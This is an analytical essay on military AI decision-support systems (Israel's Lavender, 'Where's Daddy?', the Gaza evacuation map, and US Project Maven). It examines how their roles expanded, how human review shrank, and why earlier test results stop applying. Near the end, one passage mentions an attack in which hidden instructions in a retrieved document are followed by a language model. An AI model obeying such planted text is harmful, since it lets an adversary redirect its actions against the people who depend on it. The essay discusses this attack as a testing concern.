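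The army changed its policy before it began using the software on a mass scale. In previous wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer first had to "incriminate" each one, which meant cross-checking the evidence of his rank, finding his house and establishing when he was in it. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target, regardless of rank. Analysts could do this work for a few dozen people but not for tens of thousands. One senior officer, "B.", said Israel had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were.

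About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had picked out, and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists. Lavender had been an auxiliary tool until then, but afterwards, according to the officers, they had to treat its output more or less as an order, with no duty to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone.

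The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), based on accounts from the same six officers, adds that Unit 8200 developed Lavender, adjusted its algorithm during the first weeks of the war, and judged its accuracy. The unit was therefore assessing its own tool while commanders were shouting for more targets.

At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior. American and Israeli estimates before the war had put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000, fewer than the number on the list, though the list also covered the smaller group Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The number changed constantly because the threshold did. B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold. At times officers also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. The list officers used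 when they were short of targets may therefore have been different in kind from the one the checkers had sampled.

The training data was similarly loose. A person who worked with the data scientists said they had applied the label "Hamas operative" to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. A program trained on such people will flag others who have the habits of civil servants. If the people checking the sample used the label just as loosely, they would have counted a police officer as a correct identification.

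The officers also said Lavender sometimes mistakenly flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. B. thought most mistakes came from phones, because a member of Hamas might have given his to a son, an older brother or a random man.

The remaining human check could not catch this. The officers said that for junior targets they only had to confirm that the person was a man, on the assumption that the armed groups had no women, so any woman marked as a target must be an error. They could do this by listening to the person's voice. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

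The 20 seconds covered only the check on who the person was. Permission to bomb still required an examination of collateral damage. But two officers said that in the first weeks the army had decided in advance that it could kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, so part of that examination may also have been settled before any individual case was reviewed.

An army with a list this long would be tempted to cut the checks because of the time they take. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Dwoskin reports that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. At those rates, the whole list would take between 231 and more than 23,000 shifts. The higher figure would occupy all of the roughly 300 soldiers in the target centre for eleven weeks, with no other work.

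### "Where's Daddy?"

"Where's Daddy?" is one of several programs that track the phones of people marked as targets and alert a targeting officer when one of them seems to have entered a particular place, usually the family home. The officer can then mark the house for bombing. According to +972's sources, the army preferred to bomb people at home because it could easily link a person to a house using surveillance data, while finding him during military activity was harder.

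Nothing suggests that this tool ever had a less harmful purpose, but the number of people it tracked grew. In the first two weeks, officers entered several thousand names, including members of Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said that within weeks the tool was tracking everyone Lavender had marked.

Officers could add people to the tracking system without a general approving each addition. One officer said that when the number of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 people "totally of my own accord". In retrospect, he thought this was a serious decision that people at his level perhaps should not have been making. Of everything the officers described, this comes closest to creep in the usual sense.

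*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of such systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. The decision to make every junior member a target belongs to legal qualification. Lavender did the classifying, and "Where's Daddy?" did the locating. Errors carry forward, because a tracking program follows whatever phone somebody enters, whether or not its owner belonged on the list. Tracking also adds errors of its own. +972 reports that bombs several times hit a home when the intended target was not there, because officers had not verified the information in real time.

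Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm any other technical details. The organization considers phone location too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a particular building.

### The evacuation map

On 13 October 2023 the IDF ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. To see whether they were leaving, officers used a large digital map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each one by how many of its residents had left. According to Human Rights Watch, the map used the positions of more than a million mobile phones, estimated from the cell towers each could reach, along with other surveillance data. At this point the map was a typical analysis tool, giving officers a running estimate of how many people remained in each block.

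Officers told journalists that the same information helped decide what the military could do in a given place and which types of weapon to use. A soldier's account in Dwoskin's investigation suggests how such a decision might be made, though it is unclear whether his unit used the same software. The unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a planned bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Its analysts estimated how many people were in a district by counting the phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. If a building's occupancy was 25 per cent or less, the program showed a green light, and the case could go to a commander to decide whether to bomb.

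Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district and phone data indicate that 2,000 remain. Estimated occupancy is 20 per cent, so the light is green. If the estimate misses another 1,000 people because their batteries are dead or they are children without phones, the true figure is 30 per cent and the light should not be green. Dead batteries must have been common, since Israel had cut the power lines and Gaza's only power station had stopped. Even a correct average can mislead, because the people who remain in a nearly empty district may all be sheltering in the same few buildings.

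Of the four tools, the evacuation map is the best example of a new function, because a measurement made for one purpose became an input to a different decision. An error of ten percentage points does little harm when a headquarters wants to know whether a population is moving south, but it matters a great deal when someone is deciding whether to drop a bomb.

Some physical evidence for this tool comes from the IDF's public evacuation website. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the site's source code, apparently left there by mistake. The data listed population figures, civilian movements, the presence of Israeli forces and a running count of attacks for each of the 620 blocks. Some of it seemed to be for projecting the civilian harm that attacks would cause. The data matched the state of the ground war in mid-November 2023. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where it came from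 or what the army did with it, but a file that puts evacuation figures next to attack counts is consistent with both uses. It doesn't establish that one use came before the other. The press began reporting on the map on 16 October, three days after the evacuation order, and the military may have had both uses in mind almost from the beginning.

### The Israeli military's reply

In April 2024, the IDF responded to the reports about Lavender by saying that it is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It told the Guardian that the database was not a list of confirmed operatives whom it could attack, and that it did not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. In its longer explanation, the IDF repeats this and adds that a suggestion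 from the Gospel or a person's presence in Lavender can never be the sole basis for a target. It also says that intelligence officers who identify targets do not decide on strikes, and that commanders must assess expected civilian harm for each strike individually.

Much of the IDF's account is compatible with what the officers said. The IDF was mostly describing its rules, while the officers were describing what they did in particular weeks of 2023. An army can require independent examination and still have shifts on which the examination lasts 20 seconds. The IDF also denies that its tools select targets autonomously, but +972 Magazine had not claimed that much. Its follow-up article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, said that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio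 Juris, describes the two accounts as "at least partially consonant" and treats the important issue as whether anyone did second-line analysis after the machine's initial analysis.

The IDF says it has no AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This contradicts the 2023 lecture, in which an IDF officer described a tool for "finding new terrorists" and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also insisted that people make the final decisions. His description is more believable than the later denial because he was speaking before the war to a friendly audience at Tel Aviv University and had no reason to make the army look bad. The IDF could still be right in a narrow sense if the scoring takes place in a tool other than the one it calls Lavender.

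### How reliable are these accounts?

The +972 and Guardian articles count as one piece of evidence because they rest on the same six officers. Fortune (2024) noted that none of them was named and that it could not verify what they said. Anonymity is hard to avoid, since describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. The officers criticise themselves in places and defend the system in others, and people inventing a scandal would probably have told a simpler story. B. trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier, and another officer thought it reasonable not to spend time checking junior targets.

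The officers' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. One officer, "E.", said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted two weeks at most from the start of the war, and that the army ended it mainly to save bombs. But the sample check that supposedly opened the way for it came about two weeks in, and another officer said the expansion to everyone on Lavender's list came a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. The dates matter for estimating how many people the army killed based on the 90 per cent figure. The number of people marked does not show how many strikes the army carried out, but B. spoke of thousands of people killed through the automated systems.

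Dwoskin's investigation is the most useful later check, because she interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents. Her sources confirmed the scoring and said that at the start of the war the army cut the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence needed to support a Lavender prediction from two to one. In some cases poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all, and at certain times the only check was that the target was male. One person said that halving the work was acceptable in a war, but the problem was that "they sometimes cut all the work".

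She also corrects the earlier account. Lavender dates from 2020, whereas +972's sources had said the army developed it for this war. Review times varied enormously, and the 20 seconds is one officer's description of his own practice for junior targets, which shouldn't be read as the standard for the whole army.

Dwoskin's article adds no second source for the other two famous numbers, the 37,000 people and the 90 per cent accuracy, although four of the six officers gave the 37,000 figure. Both numbers are believable as orders of magnitude.

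Outside experts have moved towards the officers' account but remain cautious. In early 2024 the RUSI analyst Noah Sylvia thought humans would still have to cross-check every output, and The Daily Mail's *Gaza civilian deaths test Israel's AI precision claims* (2024) quoted him as saying that the odds of the IDF using such an autonomous AI were low. A few months later, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledged that the Lavender reports challenged many assumptions, and judged that the evidence pointed to the IDF using AI more for speed than for accuracy. It also warned that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems, which remains true.

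The largest addition since then is *NAZA*, a documentary that opened in Venice in September 2026 and is named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the Guardian-produced film draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, present it as testimony from the people responsible. Twenty-four witnesses are much better than six, but the film is not a fully independent confirmation, because Abraham also reported the Lavender story and the film draws partly on earlier investigations.

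The military rejected the film's claim that it had approved strikes it expected to cause hundreds of deaths, Ben Kimon (2026) reported for the Israeli news site ynet. That dispute is about how many civilians commanders were willing to kill, not how the software worked. The IDF updated its explanation of the two tools on 19 October, a few weeks after the premiere, and still calls the reports of autonomous target selection completely false.

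### What grew, and who decided

Lavender's basic function probably changed less than its reputation implies. Sariel wanted a machine that would produce targets, and the lecturer said the army had used one to identify missile squad commanders in 2021, so ranking people as possible targets was the purpose from early on. The clearest changes in 2023 were less human checking and more people processed. Checks dropped from two supporting sources to one, and then sometimes to listening for a male voice, which is close to what Naarttijärvi calls a safeguard rollback. Coverage also widened from commanders to the lowest ranks and, when the definition loosened, to people who were not fighters at all.

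If the IDF's description is accurate, Lavender was always an analysis tool. Even so, some officers used it as a decision tool by passing its output on for attack after checking only the person's sex. The list of trucks changed roles in the same way.

According to the officers, the army tested a sample and then formally approved wider use, so "creep" is a poor description of the main step. Many changes of this kind go through less procedure. The problem was that the army authorised too much on the basis of one quick test. The smaller steps, such as lowering the threshold on a slow day or adding 1,200 names to the tracker, were informal.

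It is harder to say how much of the killing to attribute to the software. Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders already had the intent and that AI gave them the means to carry it out on a scale they could not otherwise have reached. Several experts in +972's follow-up attribute the killing mainly to human decisions. They have a strong case, since people chose to target junior members, to bomb them at home and to accept many civilian deaths for each. But the policy of targeting junior members, which greatly expanded Lavender's role, also depended on Lavender, because an army cannot attack tens of thousands of people one by one without first identifying them.

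By April 2024, the officers said, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets to bomb at home, partly because of American pressure. The war had also damaged or destroyed most homes in Gaza and displaced almost everyone, so a database that linked people to houses no longer showed where they were.

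## Why does a tool's role grow without a formal decision?

Officials approved many of the largest changes to Maven, usually by approving a budget, a contract or an exercise. No public document records anyone deciding that an analysis tool had become a decision tool and therefore needed different tests. Six ordinary mechanisms can cause that change without such a decision, and well-run software projects start most of them on purpose.

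### Small releases

A formal review usually needs a trigger, such as a new system, and software that arrives in small increments seldom provides one. Developers release a slightly different version, testers check what changed since the last one, and users adopt it. None of these steps requires anyone to compare the new version with the tool the buyers first specified.

The 18th Airborne Corps received Maven Smart System through releases in 90-day cycles. Its first experiment with the system, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown's CSET. By 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. With about eight cycles in two years, its role could grow that much without any single release looking like a big step.

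The corps also worked without a fixed specification. Probasco reports that O'Callaghan set goals for the developers instead of hard requirements, and that Kurilla judged progress by how efficient targeting became. Both choices helped the developers, but a list of requirements also records what a tool is for, and people have to amend it to add a new function. A goal like faster targeting can cover almost any new function without an amendment.

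### One screen

Once analysts have their data feeds on one map, developers connect it to the systems that carry orders, because retyping coordinates is slow and causes mistakes. A user can then act on a detection by pressing a button.

The Army's version of Maven Smart System is connected to the software that the Army and Marine Corps use to direct artillery. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that it can read the status of firing units and, once a person approves, send them target information and fire orders. The connection probably prevents some accidents because people no longer have to retype the information. But it also links an intelligence display directly to the guns, so a wrong label can do more damage. The Pentagon wants more of this kind of integration. DefenseScoop, a trade news site, reports that the Pentagon's budget documents for 2027 describe putting command software onto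 "a single pane of glass".

### Requests from users

During exercises, Probasco's team watched company engineers work beside soldiers and marines, teach them the system and collect feedback on which features were useful or frustrating. She thinks this contact probably led to some of the features that defence leaders praise most, including a workflow that fitted the corps's standard procedures.

Users can turn an analysis tool into a decision tool without asking for one. A soldier with too many detections on the screen might ask for a way to sort them by importance, and another might ask for the software to suggest which gun is closest. Each request is reasonable and saves work, but it also moves some judgement from the soldier to the software.

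Success also leads to further requests. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a cycle in which more data makes the tools more useful, which makes people want to add more data. They propose, for example, extending Maven to keep an up-to-date draft of the next ammunition order, because faster targeting means that artillery units will run out of shells sooner.

### Licences

Buying access for another headquarters looks like buying more of the same product, so it may not prompt new questions about testing. The Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to widen access to the Maven Smart System, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

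A headquarters that gets a Maven licence does not also get the 18th Airborne Corps's years of practice. In a May 2026 evaluation of civilian-harm policy, the Pentagon's inspector general noted that most combatant commands had not recently carried out strikes and had less experienced staff and less guidance on civilian harm (DoD OIG, 2026). The evaluation was not about Maven, but it describes many of the headquarters that now have it.

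New users also apply a tool to other missions. The Marine Corps has required its units to use a new situation-report app that runs inside Maven Smart System. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the military is choosing further uses "organically", as units acquire such tools and experiment with them.

The system gained formal status after its use had spread. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told DefenseScoop (2026) that she had expected it to become a program of record because of the past year's wider deployments and larger contracts.

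### Language models

Unlike Maven's early detectors, a general-purpose language model has no fixed list of things for testers to measure. As soon as it is installed, it can be used to summarise, explain, rank and recommend, and nobody has to build those functions separately or submit them for approval.

CSIS describes an example that Palantir published in March 2026. Detections from drone sensors went into Maven Smart System and then to an AI agent, which recommended possible next steps. The detector's task had not changed, but the agent now used its output to give advice. Because this is a vendor's example, it shows what the platform allows but is not evidence of how any unit uses it.

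IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* calls these systems a neglected source of military risk. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would limit language models to narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of documents that allies are allowed to see. Testers would then know what to test, but someone would have to stop users from asking the model for anything else.

### Tempo and staff

A tool can also become more important without gaining any functions. At first it saves time on a job that people could still do by hand. Commanders then use the saved time to handle more targets, or the organisation cuts posts. Eventually, doing the job by hand would be too slow, and the people who knew how have moved on. The tool's instructions may still describe it as optional.

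The 18th Airborne Corps routinely switches off inaccurate algorithms. This is a good safeguard, but it works only if the corps has another way to do the job. A cell of 20 people could switch off one bad algorithm but could hardly go back to doing everything by hand. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list this loss of resilience among the risks, along with pressure to cut the time or people available for complex judgements.

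Staff numbers can also fall for reasons unrelated to the software, and the remaining staff then rely on it more. Something similar may have happened among the people who worked on protecting civilians.

### The civilian-harm staff and the AI assistant

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian harm, due for completion by September 2025. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), it called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. It also called for "red teams", independent groups that look for mistakes such as a misidentified target. By late 2024 the department had filled nearly all of the 166 positions (Stimson Center, 2024). Congress had separately required the department to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supplied expertise to the commands.

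In February 2025 the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Secretary of the Army each sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposals to eliminate or greatly reduce the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers advised him to keep the civilian-protection programme. The centre had about 40 people in January 2025 and nine by the end of September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The department calls this a reduction of about two thirds, but it is closer to four fifths. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which runs the war with Iran, went from ten people to one.

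The cuts went ahead even though DoD OIG found that, as of April 2026, Hegseth had still not announced a decision on the proposals. The department had put cuts into its 2026 budget estimates, and many offices acted as if the matter were settled. The programme's steering committee stopped meeting after December 2024. One command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025, and an official at another did not want to spend resources on a programme that might change. The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian-harm incidents that was due to open in October 2025.

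During the same fiscal year, the centre built a prototype AI assistant. The centre loaded its reference material on civilian harm into AskSage, the Army's general AI platform, and worked with a company to connect the assistant to Maven Smart System. In the 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise, the 18th Airborne Corps's civil affairs staff used the assistant to check information about the civilian surroundings of an operation. The department reports that the time this took fell by 97 per cent.

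The department doesn't say how long the checks took before the 97 per cent cut, or whether the faster checks were as accurate. The cut could be a great improvement, or it could mean that people stopped checking properly. Even so, three other Army corps asked for enhanced versions, which the department says would "improve targeting and operational decisions". The tool was built to help staff understand where civilians are, but after one successful exercise, requests from users were moving it towards use in targeting.

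The Pentagon's account describes a prototype AI assistant that sped up one kind of check for a corps's civil affairs staff, who were not the civilian protection staff losing their jobs. It doesn't show the assistant investigating who had died in a strike, which was a large part of the lost staff's work. The account therefore doesn't support press headlines suggesting that AI replaced those staff. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) mentions the cuts and the AI together, and Zhang's headline says the Pentagon is using AI "instead". No public evidence shows a command relying on the assistant in a war.

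If a command has one civilian-harm specialist where it used to have ten, it may come to depend on an assistant that promises to save 97 per cent of the time, even if nobody planned it. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands told the inspector general that losing the staff and funding raised the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. The department's policy chief replied that reviews were under way but did not accept that he needed a plan to ensure compliance with the law. The Joint Staff maintained that the department was still meeting its legal duties. Rose and Allam reported in August that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration of the programme.

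Using the assistant could still be a good idea. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that AI could keep no-strike lists current and speed up assessments of civilian harm after strikes. Those benefits are more plausible when specialists are there to notice the assistant's mistakes.

### Why the label stays the same

"Decision support" is an old and broad term. Wood and colleagues trace such systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm research institute, notes that militaries use them in several phases of targeting, whereas autonomous weapons are used only in the phase when forces carry out the attack. A tool can therefore move from sorting video to nominating targets to choosing weapons and still be called decision support.

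Suppose drones find 200 trucks in a day. The first version of the software draws boxes around all 200, and an officer decides which ones matter. The second sorts them by score, the third displays only the top ten, and the fourth proposes one truck and an aircraft to hit it. The same officer approves or refuses each strike, so the written procedure can stay unchanged. But from the third version on, the software leaves at least 190 trucks off the officer's screen, and nobody approves those omissions.

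*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, describes the change as a shift from decision-maker to supervisor. The officer keeps his authority, but the system ranks and narrows his options before he sees them. The essay does not measure how much this affects people's choices. Still, officials can truthfully say at every stage that a human makes the decision, so anyone who watches only for the loss of human approval will miss the change.

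### The case for letting tools grow

Delivering software in increments is deliberate policy. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, explain that the Pentagon reorganised its purchasing in 2020 after long-standing criticism that its processes were too rigid, too slow and badly matched to modern software. If a buyer fixes every requirement years in advance, the software may match the contract but arrive long after users have stopped wanting it. As Cukor put it, "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition." The newer pathway for software gets a basic working version to users and then improves it in short cycles.

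Maven is a good example of why letting requirements change works. Had they been fixed, the corps might have had to keep the disappointing tool from its first trial.

Commanders also have to compare a tool with what they would use otherwise. For air strikes, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that staffs have built target lists mostly in spreadsheets and slides, which are hard to keep consistent. They warn that mix-ups between versions can endanger civilians or friendly troops. They also point to the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, both of which happened despite large staffs and elaborate procedures. If an imperfect tool leads to fewer disasters like these, a commander who adopts it before testing ends may be acting responsibly.

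This is a strong argument for changing software often, but it gives much less reason to leave new uses unmeasured, because a 90-day cycle offers about four chances a year to measure them. People can also check the claim that a tool beats the alternative. Lugo and Davis followed an imaginary AI programme through the pathway's planning rules and found little or no guidance on when to retrain a model or what to do when its performance drifts. A real programme can still do more than the rules require, as the corps did by testing continuously.

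### Telling healthy adaptation from unexamined growth

The most useful evidence would be test results for the new use, collected before people came to depend on it and judged against a standard set in advance. For the truck software, that means measuring how often the top ten on its list at dusk are real military targets, and how often officers choose correctly without the list. Both numbers are necessary because the case for an imperfect tool depends on whether officers do worse without it.

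Evidence that people have rejected functions, and not only added them, would also make a programme easier to trust. In a healthy programme, some functions fail their trials, reviewers reject a fair number of proposals, and users occasionally switch something off, as the corps's soldiers did.

Units would also need a dated record of what they use the tool for, to compare with what the testers examined. CSET recommends that units appoint an officer to document system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already do for accidents. An empty log could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody was looking. A simpler test is to run an exercise with the software turned off. If the staff can't finish the job, the tool has become necessary, whatever its official status.

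Very little of this evidence is public for Maven since 2024. The only published result for the civilian-harm assistant is the time saved. The cancelled database would have recorded civilian harm in a standard form across the department. Without it, it will be harder to find out whether faster checks lead to more mistakes.

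## Why do the original test results stop applying?

When a tool is given a new role, its old test results remain true, but using them to justify that role takes a further argument, which people often skip. Suppose testers found that the truck software detected nine out of ten trucks in daytime video of desert roads. That result does not by itself show that the software can be trusted with a target list.

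### From a test score to a claim about use

Engineers call the full reasoning an assurance case. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) divide it into three parts. The claim is what must be true for a system to be acceptable for its intended use. The evidence is what testers have observed. The argument is the reason observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in service. Richard, Frase and colleagues worry most about cases that look like proper assurance from the outside because they have claims and evidence, but have no sound argument connecting them.

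Any test covers one version of a system, under certain conditions, on a limited sample, using measures that somebody chose. For the truck software, that might be the first release, in clear daylight, on 2,000 frames of video, scored by the share of trucks it found. The score supports a claim about use in the field only to the extent that all four match that use. If the software is now on its fourth release, or it is dusk, or the drone is over a bridge unlike anything in the sample, or the user cares more about false alarms than missed trucks, someone has to explain why the old score still applies.

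It is sometimes easy to predict from test results how software will handle untested cases. If it coped with red, white and grey trucks, it will probably cope with blue ones. But such predictions are riskier for machine learning than for ordinary software. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that models can react to small changes in input, that their output depends on their training data in complex ways, and that developers change configurations quickly. It concludes that these factors undermine testers' ability to generalise from particular tests.

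Manson gave Hendrix an example from the Pentagon's work on drone boats. In video demonstrations, one of them for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Maven's algorithms could identify Chinese destroyers. But a drone boat sits low in the water, and spray on its camera lens sometimes made the algorithm lose track of a ship.

Bad test results are a better guide than good ones to how software will perform at a harder job. If the software misses half the trucks at noon, there is no reason to expect it to do better at dusk, so a buyer can reject it for use at dusk without testing it again. A good score at noon does not show how well it will work at dusk.

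### What changes when labels become nominations

Suppose officers start using the truck software to nominate targets. They now need tests that support the claim "this is a launcher worth attacking" rather than "this is a truck". The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, writes that machine learning can help sort large amounts of data if definable signatures exist. A tank has a recognisable shape, but a warehouse that supplies a rocket battery looks like any other warehouse.

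An early trial of Maven with the 18th Airborne Corps gave good evidence that the program could find a tank and pass its location along, but no evidence that it could tell a working tank from a wreck. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a summer evening in 2020 when the program scanned satellite images of an Army base in North Carolina and suggested a target. Soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The target was a decommissioned tank, which is a correct choice on a practice range, but firing at one in a war would probably waste a rocket.

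The footage also changes. Testers use selected clips, perhaps with a truck in most of them, but in service the software examines everything the drones film. A different mix of objects can change the share of flags that are right, even if the model is as good as before. An officer who works down from the top of a list sorted by score also depends on the software's accuracy at its highest scores, which an average over all scores can hide.

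Errors also do more harm when the software is used to choose targets, and they no longer cancel out. Much of the work that Maven was meant to relieve in 2017 was counting. If the software misses ten trucks and mistakes ten other things for trucks, the weekly traffic count is still right. On a target list, the same mistakes could leave ten launchers in action and expose ten harmless vehicles to attack. A test that scored only the totals would not have detected these errors. The acceptable error rate also depends on the place. People in the programme told Manson that an algorithmic war at sea, where a miss hits water, was very different from one in a city, where a miss hits civilians.

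The users and the software around the model can also change. An imagery analyst who has used the detector for months may know that tarpaulins confuse it, but an artillery officer who sees only an icon on a map may not, and the map may not display the score. If a filter removes low-scoring detections before they reach the officer, what the officer sees depends as much on the filter's setting as on the model, and the original testers may never have seen that setting.

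An enemy always has reason to hide launchers from drones. Once detections lead to strikes, the enemy also gains when the software mistakes decoys for launchers, because a cheap plywood launcher may draw an expensive missile. Test footage filmed before the enemy knew what the software was built to detect will contain few such decoys. Richard and colleagues describe another kind of attack, in which someone hides instructions in a document and a language model that retrieves the document follows them. There was no reason to test for this in a detector that only draws boxes, because it can't follow instructions in a document.

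Finally, users may have less time than analysts in a test, who can often pause the video and go back. GZERO Media (2026), relying on Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, and that people's ability to cross-check is eroding. An NGA official described the same fivefold gain in speed to Manson, so the two figures may well come from a single estimate. If the pace did rise that much, a test in which people checked each detection at leisure measured software and people working together in a way that the force no longer uses.

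### What is public about Maven's accuracy

The public figures on how well Maven identifies objects are few and old. Kraus, summarising Manson's book, writes that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time in the early deployments. The best-known figures come from an early 2024 Bloomberg article. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose accuracy could fall to 30 per cent in snow.

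The snow figure deserves some caution because it comes second-hand from *Project Maven* (2024), a pro-Russian source with an obvious interest in making the system look bad. However, the article quotes the figure from Bloomberg, and its 84 and 60 per cent figures match other summaries of the same report. Lower accuracy in snow is also plausible, since Maven's training data was reportedly weighted towards deserts.

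"Correctly identify" is ambiguous, but the natural reading is the share of real tanks that the soldiers or the software recognised. On that reading, out of 100 tanks, the soldiers missed 16, Maven missed 40, and Maven in snow missed 70. These figures help an analyst trying to find an armoured unit, but they don't include how many tractors the software mistook for tanks, which matters more to someone choosing what to hit. Kraus's figure is about false detections, so the two results don't show that Maven improved from under 50 per cent to 60. There is no snow figure for the soldiers, who presumably also do worse in snow.

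Even with a score of 60 per cent, Maven could still be the better choice for some jobs. The Modern War Institute notes that algorithms can process more than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. Suppose there are 1,000 images with one tank in each, and the analysts have time to open only 100. At 84 per cent, they find 84 tanks. The software examines all 1,000 images and, at 60 per cent, finds 600. This makes the software much better for searching, even with many false alarms, because the analysts can discard those later. Whether it is also better for nominating targets depends on how many false alarms there are and who removes them, and the Bloomberg figures don't cover either.

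The figures of 60 and 30 per cent are too old to quote as Maven's accuracy today, because developers have had almost three years to improve the models. But newer public figures tend to be about speed and reach. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, told an industry audience that nothing in targeting was more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He then said that the best way to measure the year was "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models produce their detections. By that measure, delays had fallen 80 per cent in a year. He gave no error rate, although the NGA was receiving millions of detections a day. If only 1 per cent of one million daily detections were false, there would be 10,000 false detections a day.

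The NGA does test its models. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) describes a plan to judge them by a common standard. Whitworth said then that a wrong identification might lead to an apology on behalf of the nation. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one for Maven. It has since invited companies into a 90-day process, and accredited models count as "vetted for operational use", according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

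Whether a model's test results are sufficient depends on how it is used. An accreditation process can establish that a model recognises launchers well in satellite images. An analyst counting the launchers at a base can rely on that, but a commander deciding whether to bomb one needs more, including some assurance about the other programs and people involved.

Maven may have been tested properly even though no scores are published. The project once had its own director of test and evaluation, who ran developmental testing of its AI models, according to AIAA's *Yevgeniya "Jane" Pinelis*, a biography from an American aerospace society. Probasco withheld details of the system because it was in operational use, which is a good reason. But independent evaluations are also hard to find. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, has chapters on a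 healthcare records system and a command-and-control system among its department-wide programmes, but no entry for Maven there or among the Army's programmes. This may be because the report covers the year before Maven Smart System became a program of record.

### When the model, the world or only the use changes

Test results can go out of date when developers change the model. A new release of the truck software might detect vans better and trucks worse. The usual safeguard is version control, which records every change to the software. Each new version has a number, and testers can rerun the old tests on it before anyone installs it.

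Test results can also go out of date because the world changes while the software stays the same. Snow falls, the enemy buys different trucks, or the unit moves to a city. Engineers watch for this with drift monitoring, which compares incoming data with the training and test data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. If a model was trained on images of sand, snow in new images should set off the alarm. Engineers have tools for both problems, but neither tool is perfect, and Lugo and Davis found the Pentagon's guidance on drift weak.

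In the remaining case, only the use changes, as with the night-shift officer who sorts trucks by score. The software, camera, road and trucks are the same as before, so the scores have their usual spread. Version control and drift monitoring would detect no change, because neither tracks how people use the scores.

The standard approach to testing misses this kind of change, and better monitoring of the same things wouldn't catch it. Richard and colleagues found that established practice treats evidence as current until someone declares a change to the system's configuration. Sorting a list isn't a configuration change, so nobody has anything to declare. The evacuation map in Gaza may be an example, if the army began using it for bombing decisions only later.

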